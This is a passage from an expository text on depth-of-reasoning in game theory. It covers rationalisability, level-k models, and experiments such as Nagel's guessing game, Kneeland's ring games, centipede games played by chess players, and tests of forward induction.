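All nine actions are rationalisable, but Ann never plays e or f above level 1. Each is a best response only if she thinks both c and d are possible. For example, if she gives c a probability of 0.4 and d 0.6, e is worth 2.6 to her and no other action is worth more than 2.4. If she rules out d, x is always better than e and f, and if she rules out c, y is always better than both.

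Bob has a similar problem. He plays c only if he thinks both e and x are possible, and d only if he thinks both f and y are. For him to play c at one level and d at another, Ann would have to play each of these four actions at some level.

They cannot do so from any one guess. No conjecture makes both c and d best responses for Bob, because his payoffs from a and b always add up to 4 while those from c and d add up to at most 3. One of the two, say d, is therefore missing from his level-1 choices. No conjecture of Ann's makes both f and y best responses either, so one of those is also missing at level 1. Ann has no reason to start playing her missing choice until Bob's choices include d, and Bob has no reason to start playing d until Ann's include both f and y. Neither missing choice is therefore added at any later level, so Ann never has grounds to expect both c and d. If c is missing instead,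 the same argument applies with e and x.

Rationalisability avoids this problem because it has no starting point, so the conjectures that support e, f, c and d can all depend on one another.

The proof that no smaller game works starts from the set of conjectures that support each action. If a player has only three actions, either one conjecture makes all three best, or two can be best together while the third is a best response to a single action by the opponent. In either case, some guess leads to all three being included by level 2, and the opponent's actions follow. Games with four actions for each player need a longer argument. However, four actions each are enough if each level responds only to the level just below it, as Liu and Ziegler note using an example by Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Terri Kneeland.

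### Guessing a fraction of the average

Nagel (1995) reports the best-known experiment on depth of reasoning in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. In each session, 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and the others won nothing. Nagel ran three sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3, each lasting four rounds.

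If p is 2/3, the target can never be above 66.7. If nobody chooses a number higher than that, the target cannot be above 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. The numbers eliminated at each step are only weakly dominated, so the game tests a concept closely related to rationalisability.

In the first round, nobody chose 0 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average choice was about 27 for p = 1/2 and 37 for p = 2/3. Nearly half the choices were close to 50p or 50p², the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning from a guess of 50. At most a tenth reflected three or more steps.

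People seem to have started from a guess of 50 instead of eliminating numbers from the top. With p = 2/3, elimination would lead to clusters at 67, 44 and 30, but the choices did not follow that pattern. When p was 4/3, no number was dominated, yet choices clustered around steps from 50. The two ways of counting steps can also give different results for the same person. With p = 2/3, a choice of 33 is one step from 50 but survives two rounds of elimination.

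Few of these choices were clearly mistakes. With p = 1/2 the target was about 13.5, so a perfect reasoner who knew what the others would do would have chosen about 13, not 0. The choices above 50, made by 6% of players in those sessions, are harder to justify. Because the prize was fixed, players had little reason to prefer one number to another on grounds of fairness. The numbers fell in later rounds, but the most common choice stayed about two steps from the previous round's average. Nagel attributed the fall to learning from experience, not to deeper reasoning.

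### Four players in a ring

The games in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (Kneeland 2015) avoid the need for a starting guess. Players 1 to 4 form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. Player 4 has a strictly dominant strategy, so she needs only to be rational to find her rationalisable choice. Player 3 must also believe that player 4 is rational, and each player further back needs one more layer of belief.

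The game has two versions, which differ only in player 4's payoffs. These are the same numbers in a different order, so a different strategy is dominant in each version. A person in position 1 who reasons as far as player 4 should notice this and may change her own choice. Kneeland assumes that someone who does not reason that far makes the same choice in both versions.

| What the choices were consistent with | Share of subjects |
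|---|---|
| **Being rational** | 93% |
| **And believing that others are rational** | 71% |
| **And believing that others believe this too** | 44% |
| **And at least one more layer** | 22% |

Nearly everyone could therefore recognise a dominant strategy, but fewer than half behaved as if they had reached the third layer.

These figures describe behaviour in one kind of game and may not reflect a fixed trait. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect a person's measured order of rationality enough to invalidate the measure. In an earlier version of their experiment, the correlation between people's levels in ring games and in number-guessing games was only 0.10.

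### Limited ability or doubt about others?

Someone who stops after two steps of reasoning may have run out of patience, or may doubt that the others will go any further. To separate these explanations, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, had people play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers, and told them that the computers were fully rational. In a second treatment, the same people played against choices that human participants had made earlier, so neither treatment had a live opponent to whom they could be generous.

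People reasoned further against the computers, and more of them chose equilibrium strategies, so doubt about other people explains some of the shortfall in ordinary experiments. Many still fell short of equilibrium when they had no reason to doubt their opponent, which points to limits in their own reasoning. Levels of reasoning also became more stable, with about 38% of participants at the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than chance would produce.

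In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) looked for people who think about their opponents without assuming they are rational. In one of their examples, Bob has these payoffs in both versions of a game.

| Bob's payoff | Ann: a | Ann: b | Ann: c | Ann: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: a** | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| **Bob: b** | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
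| **Bob: c** | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| **Bob: d** | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Ann's dominant strategy is a in version one and d in version two. If Bob is certain that she is rational, he plays b in version one and a in version two. Suppose instead he thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she picks the row containing her lucky number, which is c in version one and a in version two. In version one, his expected payoff is then 15.2 from d and 13.2 from b, so he switches to d. He still plays a in version two.

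If Bob thought that Ann had no method, he would expect the same of her in both versions and would not change his choice. If he plays d and then a, he has changed his choice, but not in the way that certainty about her rationality would require. He is therefore reasoning about how she thinks without being certain that she is rational.

Friedenberg and Kneeland found a gap of this kind in at least 60% of their subjects, and those with the gap earned more on average than those without it. Limited ability does not explain why these subjects depart from common belief in rationality. Other people do seem to reach a limit. According to Chen and colleagues, Jin (2021) classed about half of the experimental subjects who stopped at the second or third order of rationality as unable to go further.

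### Paying for a predictable opponent

Level-k models assume that players can always predict what those who reason less than they do will choose. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, tested whether people feel able to make such predictions. The larger of their two main games is below, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C | Bob: D |
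|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **Ann: b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann: c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **Ann: d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

Two separate cycles of beliefs make every action rationalisable. In the first, Ann plays a if she expects C, and Bob plays C if he expects b. Ann plays b if she expects B, and Bob plays B if he expects a. The second cycle links c, D, d and A in the same way. If level-0 players choose at random, level-1 Ann plays a, level-1 Bob plays C, and all higher levels stay in the first cycle. If Ann reasons this way, she expects Bob to play only B or C, so her best choice is worth at least 12.13 to her.

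In the smaller game, Bob has a strictly dominant strategy, and Ann's best response to it gives her exactly 12. A level-k reasoner should therefore prefer the larger game. Someone who believes that Bob is rational but can predict nothing more may prefer the smaller game, because she can predict his choice there from that belief alone.

The 235 participants, all students at the University of Toronto, chose an action in each game and then stated how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of playing it. They did this once against an undergraduate and once against an economics PhD student. The opponents had made their choices and been paid in earlier sessions, so participants had little reason to be generous.

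In 55% of the 470 comparisons, participants valued the smaller game at least as highly as the larger one. The share hardly changed when the researchers excluded people whose valuations made no sense given their own choices, so failure to optimise does not explain it. In the larger game, 77% of choices were a or b, which look like level-k reasoning. But many of the participants who chose them evidently had little confidence in their predictions. One participant wrote that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

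About 21% of participants favoured the smaller game only against undergraduates, and 12% did so only against PhD students, although the researchers had expected the PhD students to seem harder to predict.

The result depends on level 0 choosing at random. A player who started from a different guess could end up in the second cycle, where her best choice may be worth as little as 10.40. She would then have a good level-k reason to prefer the smaller game.

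### Who stops the centipede?

For sequential games, the classic experiment is Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Two players faced piles of 40 cents and 10 cents. The first player could either take the larger pile and leave the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubled both piles and gave the other player the same choice. The game lasted at most four or six moves, depending on the version.

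A first player who reasons by backward induction takes the 40 cents at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. In 23 games, both players passed every time. Nagel noted that, unlike in the number-guessing game, play stayed far from equilibrium even as people gained experience.

In the basic four-move version, about a quarter of the players who reached the last move passed. Passing gave them $1.60 instead of $3.20 and gave the other player $6.40. The opponent has no further move, so no belief about the opponent can explain this choice, and these players were either generous or mistaken.

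Earlier passes need no such explanation. A player at the third move can take $1.60, or pass and get $0.80 if the other player then takes and $6.40 if the other player passes. Passing is better on average if the other player passes more than 1/7 of the time, and players at that move actually passed about 1/4 of the time. A selfish player with accurate beliefs would therefore have passed. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of people were altruists, and showed that even so few can make it worthwhile for everyone else to pass for a while.

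In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had chess players play the centipede game. At tournaments, 69% of first movers stopped at once, including every grandmaster. In the laboratory, students stopped at once in 3% of games against each other but in 30% of games against chess players. The students were equally good at backward induction in both cases, so the difference must come from what they expected of their opponents, or perhaps from feeling less generous towards them.

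Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got the opposite result in *Checkmate* (2011). Fewer than 4% of the games between their chess players ended at the first move, and none of their grandmasters stopped there. The chess players also played a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can force a win. Working backwards, the same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Players cannot gain by cooperating in this game. Many of the chess players solved it, but those who did were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

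The two studies are hard to reconcile, but the second shows that passing is poor evidence that a player failed to reason backwards. Players may instead pass because they are unsure about the other player or want to increase the total. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, provides clearer evidence of such doubt. In two experiments with sequential games, experts took advantage of opponents who were weak at backward induction, whether they knew that the opponent was inexperienced or had to infer it from earlier play. Concern for the other player's payoff played no part in this. A model in which people look only a few moves ahead, and are unsure how far others look, fitted the choices better than level-k did.

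### Does turning down money send a message?

If Bob reasons by forward induction, he will read Ann's decision to go In as a sign that she plans to play B. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested this in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993). If the two players matched, one earned 600 points and the other 200, and the action they matched on determined who earned more. If they failed to match, both earned nothing. In one treatment, the first player could instead take an outside option that gave each player 300.

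Without an outside option, players failed to match more than half the time. When the first player had one and turned it down, about 90% of games ended in that player's favourite match, as forward induction predicts.

However, another treatment reduced the outside option to 100. Both ways of matching pay more than that, so the second player cannot infer anything from the first player turning it down. The first player's favourite match still occurred in about 63% of games. It occurred about as often in a treatment with no outside option, in which one player chose first and the other chose without seeing the move. Part of the apparent success of forward induction therefore comes from the first move making one player's favourite outcome more prominent.

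This is hard to explain with theories that treat the order of hidden moves as only a convention for drawing the game tree. Lin (2024) found a similar effect in the dirty-faces game, in which players try to infer something about themselves from what others do. People behaved differently in two strategically equivalent versions of the game, as a cognitive hierarchy model for sequential games had predicted.

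In Cooper and his colleagues' main treatment, prominence and forward induction favoured the same outcome. Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel tested a game in which the two favoured different outcomes in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (2016). After the first player declined the outside option, forward induction selected one equilibrium, but another was more prominent and less risky. Behaviour fitted the second equilibrium much better.

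That does not prove that people cannot reason by forward induction. A first player who doubts that the second will understand the signal has good reason to take the outside option, and a second player who cares about fairness may not want to reward the first for turning it down. Balkenborg and Nagel found that standard models of fairness, with parameter values taken from other experiments, also predicted that forward induction would play no role in their game.
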